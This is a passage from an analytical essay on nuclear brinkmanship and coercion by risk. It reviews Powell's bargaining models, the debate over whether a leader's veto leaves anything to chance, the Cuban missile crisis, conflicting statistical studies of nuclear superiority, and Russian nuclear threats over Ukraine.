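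For this reason, there should be no crisis if both states know which of them has more resolve. The less resolved state would only be choosing between conceding now and conceding later after running some risk, so it concedes now, even if it doesn't know exactly how resolved its rival is. Crises happen when each state thinks it may well be the more resolved. As neither gives way, each learns that the other is tougher than it had thought, until one decides that the hope of winning is no longer worth the danger. In Powell (1990), *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, states likewise exert pressure by varying the risk until one finds it too high and withdraws. None of this requires leaders who enjoy taking risks, since, as Powell stresses, they may hate every step and still hate backing down more.

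### How the more resolved side can lose

In a hypothetical crisis between two states, A and B, each further step carries a new 1 per cent chance of disaster. A's resolve is 20 per cent, meaning its loss from a disaster would be 4 times its gain from prevailing instead of submitting. B's resolve is 15 per cent, so its loss would be about 5.7 times its gain.

Before each step, a state has to compare this danger with the chance that its rival is about to give way. A should take one more step only if it sees a better than 4 per cent chance that B will then quit. B is less resolved, so it needs about a 5.7 per cent chance that A will quit. Suppose B has a fearsome reputation, so A puts the chance that B will quit at only 3 per cent, while B thinks A is soft and puts the chance that A will quit at 8 per cent. A gives way, although it would have accepted more risk if it had been sure of winning.

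A full solution must also match each state's expectations to the other's behavior. The formulas in Powell's 2003 article do this for a particular family of beliefs, with the risk rising continuously. The table applies them to A and B. The middle column gives the rival's median estimate of the state's resolve, which the rival thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low.

| State | Actual resolve | What the rival expects | Risk at which it gives way |
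|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | About 3.8% |
| B | 15% | 20% | About 7.4% |

Unless disaster comes first, A ends the crisis by backing down when the total risk reaches 3.8 per cent. A gives way early because B has a reputation for toughness, and B holds out longer because it knows A expects it to be tough.

A state's resolve is the most risk it would accept if that were sure to bring victory. Both states give way at a risk far below their resolve, because holding out a little longer makes victory only somewhat more likely. In Powell's central case, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumed beliefs, and Powell offers them only as suggestive.

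The earlier models had stranger results. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, used a model in which the states take turns and found that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolved adversary. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that greater resolve can make a state less likely to prevail and even leave it worse off on average. In the 2003 version, by contrast, a state with more resolve always pushes harder if beliefs stay the same, and being thought tough always helps. How often the tougher side loses therefore depends a good deal on the model of bargaining. This is a reason to be careful about inferring resolve from the outcome of a crisis, since the winner may simply have had the better reputation.

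The 1988 article also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. The auction model suggests how this could happen. A state that mistakenly thinks it is hopelessly outmatched will concede at once, so no risk arises. If it learns that the two sides are closely matched, it may fight on. In the 2003 model, the danger is lowest when a state thinks its rival is either clearly weaker or clearly stronger, and highest in between.

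### Does it matter how fast the risk rises?

According to Powell, Nalebuff showed that a crisis need not be more dangerous when the risk rises faster, because states drop out sooner and the total risk they run stays the same. In the example above, A gives way at 3.8 per cent whether the risk takes a month or a day to reach that level, because A cares about the risk and not the time.

This result differs from Schelling's argument that a daily risk can be too large because the two make different assumptions about how long it takes to stop. In the auction model, the danger ends as soon as one side quits, whereas Schelling's roulette box keeps spinning while the rival withdraws its troops. If A takes a week to withdraw, a risk of 0.1 per cent a day adds less than one percentage point to the total, while a risk of 10 per cent a day adds about fifty. The auction result also assumes that risk rises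 smoothly. If the next step carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster, a state can't choose to run a risk of 3.8 per cent.

So faster escalation is harmless only when governments can de-escalate just as fast. Dixit and colleagues apply a similar two-sided model to the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders could take hours.

### When one side becomes safer

Powell uses the auction to examine a national missile defence, which the United States had decided in December 2002 to deploy. A defence that stops a share e of an attack reduces the American loss in a disaster from d to (1 − e)d, which makes the United States willing to run more risk. In the earlier example, with d at 19, stopping half of an attack would raise American resolve from 10 to about 19 per cent.

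With a missile defence, the United States would be more likely to intervene against a small nuclear state and would push harder once it did. If the small state had clearly been more resolved, the defence would also make the balance of resolve less clear. Powell finds that the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States rises as the defence improves, and falls below its original level only when the defence is nearly perfect. The probability that a weapon gets through also rises at first. This happens even if American leaders know exactly how well the system works. On average they are better off because they get their way more often, even though the country is more likely to be hit. As with the earlier results, the size of the effect depends on the assumed payoffs and beliefs.

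### More force brings more risk

In all these models, armies matter only because fighting creates risk, and who would win the battle makes no difference. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, takes the battle's outcome into account. In his model, a challenger chooses how much military power to use. More power gives it a better chance of winning on the ground but also makes nuclear escalation more likely.

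In an invented example, a challenger can send either a small force, with a 40 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent risk of nuclear disaster, or a large one, with an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 4 per cent risk of disaster. The challenger values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −9.

| Force sent | Risk of disaster | Chance of winning otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
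| Small | 1% | 40% | 0.31 |
| Large | 4% | 80% | 0.41 |
| Large, with a sharper trade-off | 8% | 80% | 0.02 |

The challenger sends the large force if that carries a 4 per cent risk, but the small one if the large force's risk is 8 per cent. This illustrates the stability-instability paradox, which Powell derives formally in the 2015 article. When extra force adds more nuclear risk, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence but more likely at lower ones. A defender can gain from making large attacks more dangerous and still face more small ones. Powell uses this trade-off to help explain why states choose different nuclear doctrines and force postures.

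The article's main result is that the challenger brings less power to bear when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. A probable reason is that a resolved defender will fight on, which keeps the challenger exposed to the risk that its own forces create. A large force is less dangerous to the challenger when the defender is likely to give way quickly.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) examines the same trade-off from the challenger's side. It argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional success, provided, among other conditions, that the state has an operation that can work without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. On this view, the challenger's leverage comes from what it can win on the battlefield rather than from the nuclear risk, which it tries to keep low.

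More force may not always mean more risk. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) accepts that Powell's model can explain the restraint that nuclear-armed India and Pakistan showed in the Kargil War of 1999, but argues that it cannot explain the Soviet Union's crushing of the Hungarian revolution in 1956, because a force large enough to win quickly leaves less time for things to go wrong.

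## Whether anything is left to chance if a leader must still give the order

Things can go badly wrong in a crisis without causing a nuclear war. Pilots stray across borders, ships collide, and a nuclear weapon might even explode by mistake, but missiles stay where they are until somebody orders a launch. If only the head of government can give that order, he is rational, and the other side can retaliate, then he has no more reason to give it after a clash than he had before. The rival can work this out too, so the prospect of a clash shouldn't frighten it. If this is right, Schelling has only postponed the unbelievable decision until later in the crisis.

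On this view, the risk of war is the chance of a dangerous incident multiplied by the chance that a leader responds by choosing war. A government can make incidents more likely by putting its forces on alert or moving them close to enemy forces. But if no leader would ever respond with war, the risk is zero however many incidents there are.

### Powell and Trachtenberg on who decides

Powell's auction models assume that risk rises while a crisis lasts. In 1985, before developing them, he asked what could produce such a risk. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists who tried to answer him in a 2023 article in *International Security*, report that he distinguished two models of nuclear strategy. In the risk model, leaders can't fully control escalation. In the punishment model, they stay in control and inflict limited damage while threatening more. Powell argued that the punishment model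 applies once both sides have forces that can survive an attack, because a limited strike will stay limited if leaders are rational. The threat that leaves something to chance would then depend on an irrational act, and if that act is implausible, "there is nothing to be left to chance".

The First World War looks like a counterexample if, as a familiar account holds, the statesmen of July 1914 did not want a general war but their armies' mobilisation plans took the decision away from them. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this account at the end of the Cold War, as Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023) recall in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on that article. He found remarkably little evidence that events had slipped out of control. In his reading, there was "only an abdication of control" when the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up on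 peace after weeks of stressful negotiation and let events take their course.

Trachtenberg thought this mattered for nuclear strategy because the theory of inadvertent war, on which Schelling's threat relies, rests to an extraordinary degree on that one episode. He also thought the theory was dangerous because it gives leaders an excuse to blame a war on impersonal forces, when expecting to be remembered as responsible would give them a reason to be careful.

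Other scholars dispute his reading of 1914. A reply on the forum H-Diplo argues that only the danger of war would make states compromise, so nobody could have separated the search for a settlement from the steps that raised the risk of war. The conflicting incentives of bargaining, rather than a commitment to war, may explain why the Germans showed interest in a political solution so late.

Even if Trachtenberg is right, his account doesn't fully support the objection, because war still broke out although Bethmann kept his veto. But Bethmann could hope to win, which a leader facing a secure second strike can't, so 1914 doesn't show that a leader in control would choose near-certain destruction.

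### The imperfect process of decision

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." But he added that accidents can trigger decisions, so the remedy is to constrain decisions as well as to prevent accidents.

Schelling's answer to the objection is that governments decide imperfectly. Pauly and McDermott quote a passage of *The Strategy of Conflict* in which he traces the uncertainty to accidents, third parties, "imperfection in the machinery of decision" and processes that nobody entirely understands. They also collect the book's examples. A machine may fail. A leader may panic, or a false alarm may mislead him about what the enemy is doing. Some commanders may already have authority to fire, and people without authority may make mischief. Information may reach the right person too late.

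In a RAND paper that the political scientist Janice Gross Stein quotes in the roundtable, Schelling says that a government's response in such complex situations is unpredictable "even to us". The government itself doesn't know what it would do, so it isn't hiding its intentions from the rival.

False alarms are the hardest of these for a critic to dismiss, because they could lead even a calm and rational leader to start a war. Suppose a warning system reports an incoming attack. If the attack is real and the leader waits, the country loses 100. Launching at once would destroy some of the enemy's missiles on the ground and so reduce the loss to 50, but the country would suffer that loss even if the alarm were false. If he waits and the alarm is false, the country loses nothing. He should therefore launch if he thinks the alarm is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. Ellsberg's critical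 risk is the same kind of threshold. If launching first reduced the loss only from 100 to 98, he would have to be more than 98 per cent sure that the alarm was real.

Each side also knows that the other may be making this calculation. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two rational players could fall victim to such expectations, with each one's fear of the other's fear making an attack more likely.

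However, the example also supports Powell's argument. Schelling himself found it hard to imagine how an accident, a false alarm or a moment of panic could cause a full-scale war if neither side gained anything by striking quickly. Secure second-strike forces on both sides remove most of that gain, so false alarms create the least risk in the situation where Schelling's threat is most needed.

In the article, he advised building forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders could wait for better information. He pointed out that keeping bombers in the air might cause more accidents but fewer accidental wars, since a surprise attack would miss the airborne bombers and their owner would not have to hurry. A government that took this advice would largely give up one of the sources of risk he described in the book he published the same year.

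### How chance can work through a choice

Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders usually keep control over the decision to start a nuclear war, but deny that leaders will always make it rationally. They describe three ways chance can still enter: accidents, limits of self-control, and lack of control over others.

To describe accidents, the article replaces Schelling's curved slope with a cliff that has ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps hurt but still able to decide whether to climb back up. Similarly, a leader must decide how to respond to a collision or even an accidental nuclear explosion. The danger is that he will overreact, so accidents cannot explain brinkmanship by themselves. In two of the article's examples, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and American forces mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but neither incident led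 to war. Overreaction becomes more likely when a leader assumes that the other side planned what it did. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders tend to assume this because they overestimate how united and disciplined their adversaries are.

Limits of self-control matter because a leader may act out of anger, panic or a wish for revenge. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet ambassador told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". Emotion doesn't always push towards war, though. Pauly and McDermott cite research in which anger made people take more risks, while fear made them more pessimistic and cautious. In seven experiments that the political scientist Marika Landau-Wells cites in the roundtable, people who felt wronged by another player escalated when they could respond on reflex. The players did not have to order the destruction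 of their own country, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often a leader would. Pauly and McDermott also put false alarms under self-control, although a leader who trusts a faulty radar reading may be calm.

A leader may also lack control over others. In September 1944 Arthur Harris, who commanded Britain's bombers, received clear instructions to concentrate on German oil and transport. He went on bombing cities, and only 6 per cent of the next month's bomb tonnage fell on oil targets. A commander able to fire nuclear weapons could do far more damage by ignoring his orders. Pauly and McDermott include limited war here, because it leaves the next decision to the enemy. But the enemy's leader also has a veto and the same reasons not to commit suicide, so limited war creates a risk only if that leader might misjudge the situation, lose his temper or lose control of his own forces.

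The French general Montcalm made a threat of this kind in 1757, when he besieged the British in Fort William Henry. He warned them that once his guns opened fire, he might not be able to restrain his indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. Some of the allies, who had come for plunder and felt that the terms deprived them of it, attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. This was inadvertent fulfilment, since the British had already complied. Montcalm couldn't keep his promise of safe passage because he lacked control over his allies, as he had truthfully warned.

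### Pretended madness

A leader can also pretend to have lost control of himself. Richard Nixon called this his madman theory. According to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe that he might do anything to end the Vietnam War, and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. Nixon told Henry Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control". In October 1969 Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, and the bombers then turned and circled.

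Nixon's attempt to seem unpredictable didn't work, and the North Vietnamese took him for a schemer. Pauly and McDermott quote Nguyen Co Thach, an aide to North Vietnam's chief negotiator, who later said that Nixon wanted to appear unpredictable but was withdrawing his troops, so his stick was getting "smaller and smaller".

Nixon might have failed even if his rivals had believed him, because a madman can't convincingly assure rivals that they will be safe if they comply.

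To fear an accident, a rival only has to believe that equipment and crews sometimes fail and that an ordinary person might respond badly, whereas pretended madness requires it to believe something unusual about the leader's mind. Nixon's pretense of madness also created some risk of an accident. One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two B-52s flew so close together that a later classified report called the operation unsafe.

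A leader may not foresee a real loss of self-control. But it is usually a reaction to something, so the rival may be able to prevent it. In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq that Americans would demand vengeance if it used chemical or biological weapons against their forces. Iraq could avoid that vengeance by not using them. A threat based on ordinary anger can therefore be easier to comply with than one based on madness, provided that the anger subsides when the provocation stops.

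When the danger comes from a leader's lack of control over others, he can be obviously sane, and may even plead with the rival to help him avoid a disaster. But his sanity doesn't solve the assurance problem, as the British found at Fort William Henry. Pauly and McDermott suggest that the rival must trust the threatener to stop, and that such trust builds slowly and can disappear instantly.

### Danger without leverage

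Much of the criticism in the roundtable is that these routes may explain how a war could start but not how a threat could succeed. Landau-Wells points out that a threat depends on what its target believes, so a reason for launching that occurs only to the threatener has no effect. She also argues that a mechanical failure that might happen with or without the threat is irrelevant to coercion. That is true of a constant background risk, but a government that puts its forces on alert adds to the risk and can offer to remove the added risk if the rival complies.

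The political scientist Joshua Rovner makes a more damaging argument from Jervis's observation. If leaders overestimate how disciplined their adversaries are, they won't easily believe that an adversary might lose control of its weapons. A government's rival could then ignore the danger beforehand and, if an accident happened, mistake it for a deliberate attack. Rovner adds that resorting to chance may reveal a lack of resolve, because it suggests the threatener is unwilling to make a clear threat. In their reply, Pauly and McDermott agree in principle that psychology can limit coercion, but say the net effect is unclear. They also admit they don't know where assurance comes from when a strategy depends on losing control.

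Rovner also doubts that the danger is very great. Leaders who are aggressive with conventional forces have been strikingly cautious with nuclear weapons, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that nuclear weapons frighten them. Perhaps threats that leave something to chance neither coerce anyone nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott reply that there have been only about twenty nuclear crises, and that the evidence from them is hard to interpret.

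If each of twenty crises had carried an independent 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 82 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it would have been 36 per cent. Peace so far is therefore good evidence against a very large risk but only weak evidence against a small one, and by Schelling's formula a risk just above 1 per cent can be enough to deter. If one crisis in five led to a serious clash, a leader would have to respond with war only slightly more than one time in twenty to produce that risk. The objection therefore holds only if the leader is almost certain not to give the order and the rival knows it.

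Stein doubts that even the leader knows how likely he is to give the order. She argues that people sometimes discover their preferences only by acting, and that what they do may depend on how a crisis unfolds. In the war in Ukraine, for example, a sudden defeat would be more likely to make Russia's leaders panic than slow attrition would, and panic might lead them either to negotiate or to escalate. She wants theorists to specify which conditions produce which emotions, and what a leader will then do. Pauly and McDermott accept this, and propose experiments that manipulate people's moods to test whether fear leads to submission and anger to escalation.

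They don't accept every criticism. Landau-Wells argues that limited nuclear war doesn't belong in the theory, because a rival that has already used a nuclear weapon must have thought an all-out response very unlikely, which means the threat has failed. They include it anyway, because the threat might still prevent the next explosion if the rival has become less sure of its judgement.

### Which risks survive a human veto

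The table separates the risks that remain when only the leader can order a launch from those that arise only if he gives up some of that power.

| Source of risk | Who decides | Does it survive the leader's veto? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm or misread intentions | The leader, on wrong information | Yes, but it is weak if both sides' forces are secure |
| Panic, anger or revenge | The leader | Yes, though nobody can say how large it is |
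| Accident or clash | A leader on either side, afterwards | Yes, if he might misread it or overreact |
| Limited war | A leader on either side, at each step | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pre-delegation | A commander with authority to fire | No, it needs looser control |
| Mischief with a nuclear weapon | Someone able to fire without authority | No, it needs looser control |
| Mechanical failure that sets off a weapon | Nobody, until a leader responds | Yes, if the weapon's safeguards can fail |

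Governments can reduce several of the remaining risks by adding vetoes. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making*, recommend that more than one person be required to agree before a country uses nuclear weapons, and that political leaders follow checklists, as launch officers already do. If two people would each wrongly approve a launch one time in ten, and they judged independently, both would wrongly approve it one time in a hundred. In a real crisis they would probably share the same false information and fears, so the improvement would be smaller. A government that adopted these safeguards would also have less risk to use as a threat when bargaining with an adversary.

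Loosening control has the opposite effect, since it allows a first nuclear attack that the leader never ordered. The leader of the attacked country would still have to decide how to respond. But a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is much more believable than a threat to start a nuclear war, and he might have no way of knowing that the attack was unauthorised.

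## What nuclear crises show about coercion by risk

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of shared risk making a nuclear power back down. Khrushchev had been secretly installing missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the United States. Kennedy found out, announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the missiles go. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove them. But a danger supports Schelling's idea only if the leader who gave way could see it early enough for it to affect his decision. Several of the most frightening events of that week do not meet this condition.

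### Risks that the leaders created on purpose

The blockade was dangerous because American warships might have had to stop Soviet ships by force. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, later said that its purpose was to send Khrushchev a political message, not to shoot Russians. On the day of the announcement, American nuclear forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of a five-step scale of readiness, and submarines carrying Polaris missiles left port. Two days later the bomber command reached DEFCON 2, one step short of general war. General David Burchinal, a planner on the Air Staff, recalled that the Soviets could see these signals, "and we knew they could see them".

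Khrushchev had gambled differently. He expected Kennedy to tolerate the missiles once they were in place, and so hoped to avoid a contest of nerves. He first told his ships to run the blockade, but then held them back.

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy about a tightening "knot of war" and offered to withdraw the missiles if Kennedy lifted the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. The blockade and the alerts can explain this offer, but the best-known accidents of the crisis can't, because they happened the next day.

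Fear of an invasion can also explain why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. The United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union around Cuba and could have taken the island without anybody losing control. Khrushchev's request for a promise not to invade suggests that an invasion was on his mind. This fear is hard to separate from the fear of losing control, because an invasion would also have been the kind of limited war that might spread. Kennedy's advisers expected the Soviets to retaliate somewhere if America attacked, and disagreed about whether that would lead to general war.

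The risk seems to have moved Kennedy as well. A second letter from Khrushchev added a demand that America remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the first letter and privately agreed to the second demand. Both sides made concessions to end the danger, unlike in Powell's auction, where one side drops out and the other takes the whole prize. They also couldn't end it quickly. The first letter took twelve hours to arrive and be decoded, and the second came before the Americans had answered the first.

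### Accidents, and weapons that Kennedy did not know about

On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Khrushchev's permission. Khrushchev now knew that his officers might fire without orders, and he also learned that Fidel Castro was urging a nuclear strike on the United States. Kennedy could not tell who had ordered the shooting. He used his veto to hold off immediate retaliation, and this clash between nuclear powers stopped short of war. The incident may have hurried both men toward a settlement, since each knew about it before they reached one.

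Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace the same day. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American F-102 fighters took off to protect it, carrying nuclear-tipped missiles that their pilots had authority to use. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that such a plane could easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber, so the flight may have added to his alarm. There is no sign that he knew what the F-102s carried.

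American ships were dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, and their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. An officer aboard the submarine later recalled the captain ordering his men to ready the torpedo and shouting "we will die but we will sink them all", though the captain did not fire. This may have been the closest the crisis came to nuclear war, and it gave neither leader a reason to settle because neither knew it was happening.

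The Soviets had also brought about a hundred tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba, for short-range rockets, cruise missiles and light bombers. Their troops could have used these weapons against an invasion. American leaders did not know the warheads were there, and McNamara learned of them only decades later. Moscow had forbidden the troops to fire them without permission, but the ban depended on officers obeying it, and other officers had just shot down a U-2 on their own initiative.

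Suppose Kennedy would have accepted a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to remove the missiles, and thought an invasion carried a risk of 5 per cent. If the warheads made the real risk 30 per cent, he would still have invaded, because he would have been acting on the 5 per cent. Hidden weapons make a disaster more likely without deterring anyone. They might even weaken the side that hides them, since Khrushchev knew that an American landing could turn nuclear without his order and so had one more reason to give way. (That is an inference from what he knew, and nobody has shown that it decided the matter.)

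| Risk | Where it came from | Who knew by 28 October | What it could have added to the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade and nuclear alerts | American decisions | Both leaders | A reason for Khrushchev's offer of 26 October |
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Soviet officers acting without Moscow | Both, though Kennedy could not tell who ordered it | Urgency on both sides, after the first offer |
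| U-2 over Soviet territory | A navigation error | Both knew of the flight | Some urgency at most |
| Nuclear torpedo on a hunted submarine | Soviet arming, American pursuit | Neither knew of the captain's order | Nothing |
| Tactical warheads in Cuba | Khrushchev's decision | Only the Soviet side | No restraint on Kennedy; perhaps some on Khrushchev |

The case for coercion by risk in Cuba rests mainly on the risks that the Americans created openly. That case is reasonably strong, but both sides made concessions, and the Soviets also faced a credible threat of conventional attack.

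### Two statistical studies with opposite answers

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two studies of many crises. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that states with larger nuclear arsenals than their opponents were more likely to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found no such advantage when states made explicit demands. They extended this work in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book.

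| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The state with more warheads against the state with fewer | Nuclear-armed states making threats against other states making threats |
| Cases | 26 pairs of nuclear states in crises, each counted from both sides | 210 threats, making 242 pairs of challenger and target, 1918–2001 |
| Success | Winning the crisis | The target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force |
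| Main result | The superior state wins more often | Nuclear challengers succeed 20% of the time, others 32% |

Kroenig's explanation builds on brinkmanship, arguing that a state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and so will run more risk. This effect may be small if both sides can destroy each other. For the state in Powell's model with a resolve of 10 per cent, an arsenal that reduced its loss from disaster by a tenth would raise its resolve only to about 11 per cent. The strategist Charles Glaser objected more generally in an H-Diplo roundtable that Kroenig's later book had not answered the long-standing case against the value of nuclear superiority under mutual destruction.

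The statistical result is also fragile. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data. One side's victory is by definition the other's defeat, so the 52 observations contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. Kroenig had tried to allow for this, but a coding error sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the error and adjusting for the small sample raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.072. (The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong if superiority made no difference.)

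Higgins and colleagues then questioned how Kroenig had classified particular crises. His data listed France as a nuclear power in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although it had no arsenal until 1964. Giving each of their corrections only a 5 per cent chance of being right was enough to raise the result's p-value above 0.10, already a lenient threshold. A deeper problem is that the state with more nuclear weapons also had stronger conventional forces in all but two cases, so better coding can't separate the effects of the two advantages. Across most of their tests, having a secure second strike predicted victory more reliably than having the larger arsenal, which fits a theory of shared risk better than one based on warhead counts. Higgins and colleagues warned against relying much on either finding with so few cases.

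Sechser and Fuhrmann have far more cases. After allowing for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, they estimated that nuclear challengers succeeded 29 per cent of the time and other challengers 41 per cent, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found little sign that nuclear states fail more often because they make harder demands, since only 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent of other challengers' demands. This is good evidence that owning nuclear weapons doesn't generally make demands more effective.

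It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a government deliberately creates a shared risk of nuclear war. *Standoffs* argues that leaders rarely try brinkmanship because they prefer to keep control. It lists ten successes and forty-one failures by nuclear challengers, and among the failures it finds significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two crises. By my count, the target had nuclear weapons in seven of the fifty-one challenger-target pairs, and the threat succeeded in three of those. That result can't be used to distinguish the ordinary success rate of 32 per cent from a rate of 50 per cent, because exactly three successes in seven would occur 25 per cent of the time under the first and 27 per cent under the second.

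### Why the studies disagree, and what neither measures

The studies can disagree without either miscounting, because they measure different things. In 1964 American planes carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig counts this as an American victory over the Soviets. Sechser and Fuhrmann leave it out because America demanded nothing of the Soviets. They also exclude successful deterrence, which Kroenig's broader definition of a crisis can include. A Stimson Center commentary on the dispute sensibly points out that conclusions about brinkmanship depend on a few key cases, which don't include the Congo.

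Scholars can disagree about who won even an important crisis. In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union hinted at a nuclear attack until China agreed to talks, but Chinese troops stayed on the island. Kroenig coded the crisis as a Soviet victory, although it is a stalemate in the standard database he started from. Sechser and Fuhrmann list two failed Soviet threats, but note that China joined the talks after minor fighting. Elsewhere in their book, they class the episode as an apparent success for nuclear coercion.

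Neither study measures the risk the parties perceived. Kroenig counts warheads, and Sechser and Fuhrmann record whether a challenger made a show of force, a category that includes both troop exercises and nuclear alerts. Among nuclear challengers, 78 per cent made one, compared with 74 per cent of others. To test Schelling's formula, a researcher would need to know how likely the target thought nuclear war was if it held out and if it complied, and how much it cared about the dispute.

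Perceived and real risk can differ widely. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, cites research that found no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike in 1969. Chinese leaders nevertheless feared that a Soviet peace gesture was cover for a sudden invasion. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy underestimated the risk because he did not know about the warheads his troops would have faced in an invasion. Counting weapons or alerts would not reveal either error.

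Looking only at crises that happened is also a problem. If states that know they are less resolved concede beforehand, as in Powell's auction, threats could fail often in the data even though nuclear risk settles many disputes without a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this by jointly estimating which threats states make and which succeed, and their result held. But their correction relies on what they could observe, which excludes private beliefs about resolve.

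### When a crisis is a contest in risk

Averages may also mislead because nuclear crises work in different ways. In 2019 the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sorted them by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. Control is weaker when commanders can fire without permission, when neither side knows what would provoke the other, when conventional fighting might hit nuclear forces, or when leaders can't communicate easily.

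| Type of crisis | Strong incentive to go first? | Can leaders control escalation? | Main nuclear danger | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | No | Yes | Little of any kind | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Yes | Yes | A leader deliberately uses a weapon | Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | No | No | Events get out of hand | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Yes | No | Both | A future war between America and North Korea |

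Only the third type closely matches Schelling's account. In a stability-instability crisis, such as the Doklam standoff over a disputed Himalayan border, the nuclear risk is too low for either side to exploit, and conventional strength matters more. In a staircase crisis, a leader threatens to escalate deliberately. In a firestorm, the risk is high, but each side may be too afraid of being hit first to take time to bargain.

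This could help explain the conflicting statistics. A larger arsenal might matter when one side could gain by striking first but make little difference in a crisis like Doklam, and a study that pools the two kinds would find an effect somewhere in between. However, there have been so few crises that splitting them into four groups leaves very few in each.

The classification also depends on judgements about what leaders believed. In 1962 the United States could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 nuclear warheads at the Soviet Union, which had far fewer that could reach America. Some of Kennedy's advisers thought this gave him an advantage, but Kennedy doubted it, which is partly why Cuba counts as brinkmanship. With the same balance of forces, the crisis might have counted as a firestorm if the president had trusted in a first strike.

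### Russian threats over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought nuclear threats back into the daily news. Voice of America counted 135 of them by December 2024. Perkovich considers only one of these serious. Most were what he calls allusions (reminders that Russia has nuclear weapons and that nuclear war would be terrible) or gestures. One gesture was a strategic exercise that Putin attended days before the invasion, which was filmed from many angles.

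Perkovich judges a statement by whether it came from the leader who can order a launch, whether it made a clear demand, whether the state's losses met its own stated conditions for nuclear use, and whether the state had to act soon. He treats a physical step as graver if it is rare, involves nuclear weapons, and looks more like preparing an attack than protecting forces. Secrecy also makes a step graver, in his view, because a government that means to fire will try to hide its preparations. This is a problem for coercion by risk, because the steps that most increase the danger may be the ones the rival is least likely to see.

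The exception came in September and October 2022, when Russian forces were retreating. Putin said that Russia would use every weapon available to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence agencies, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told President Biden that the chance of Russian nuclear use was as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt.

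That figure was conditional on such a collapse. If officials had put the chance of collapse at one in five, the overall risk would have been up to 10 per cent. By Schelling's formula, a 10 per cent risk is enough to deter a government that would lose more than nine times as much from nuclear use as it would gain from defiance. But the country most likely to be hit was not among those supplying weapons, and they may have weighed the risk differently.

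Putin's threat was also closer to a staircase than to Schelling's slope, because he warned that he would choose to use nuclear weapons, not that events might take the choice away from him. Western governments could still fear losing control of events after he used them. Perkovich adds that leaders in such crises exploit the horror of nuclear war, which may affect people more than any estimate of its probability.

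In November 2022 Ukraine retook the city of Kherson, in a region that Russia had claimed to annex weeks earlier, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But the Russian army withdrew without a general collapse, and Ukraine did not reach Crimea, so the conditions in the American estimate never arose. Kherson is therefore weak evidence that the threat failed.

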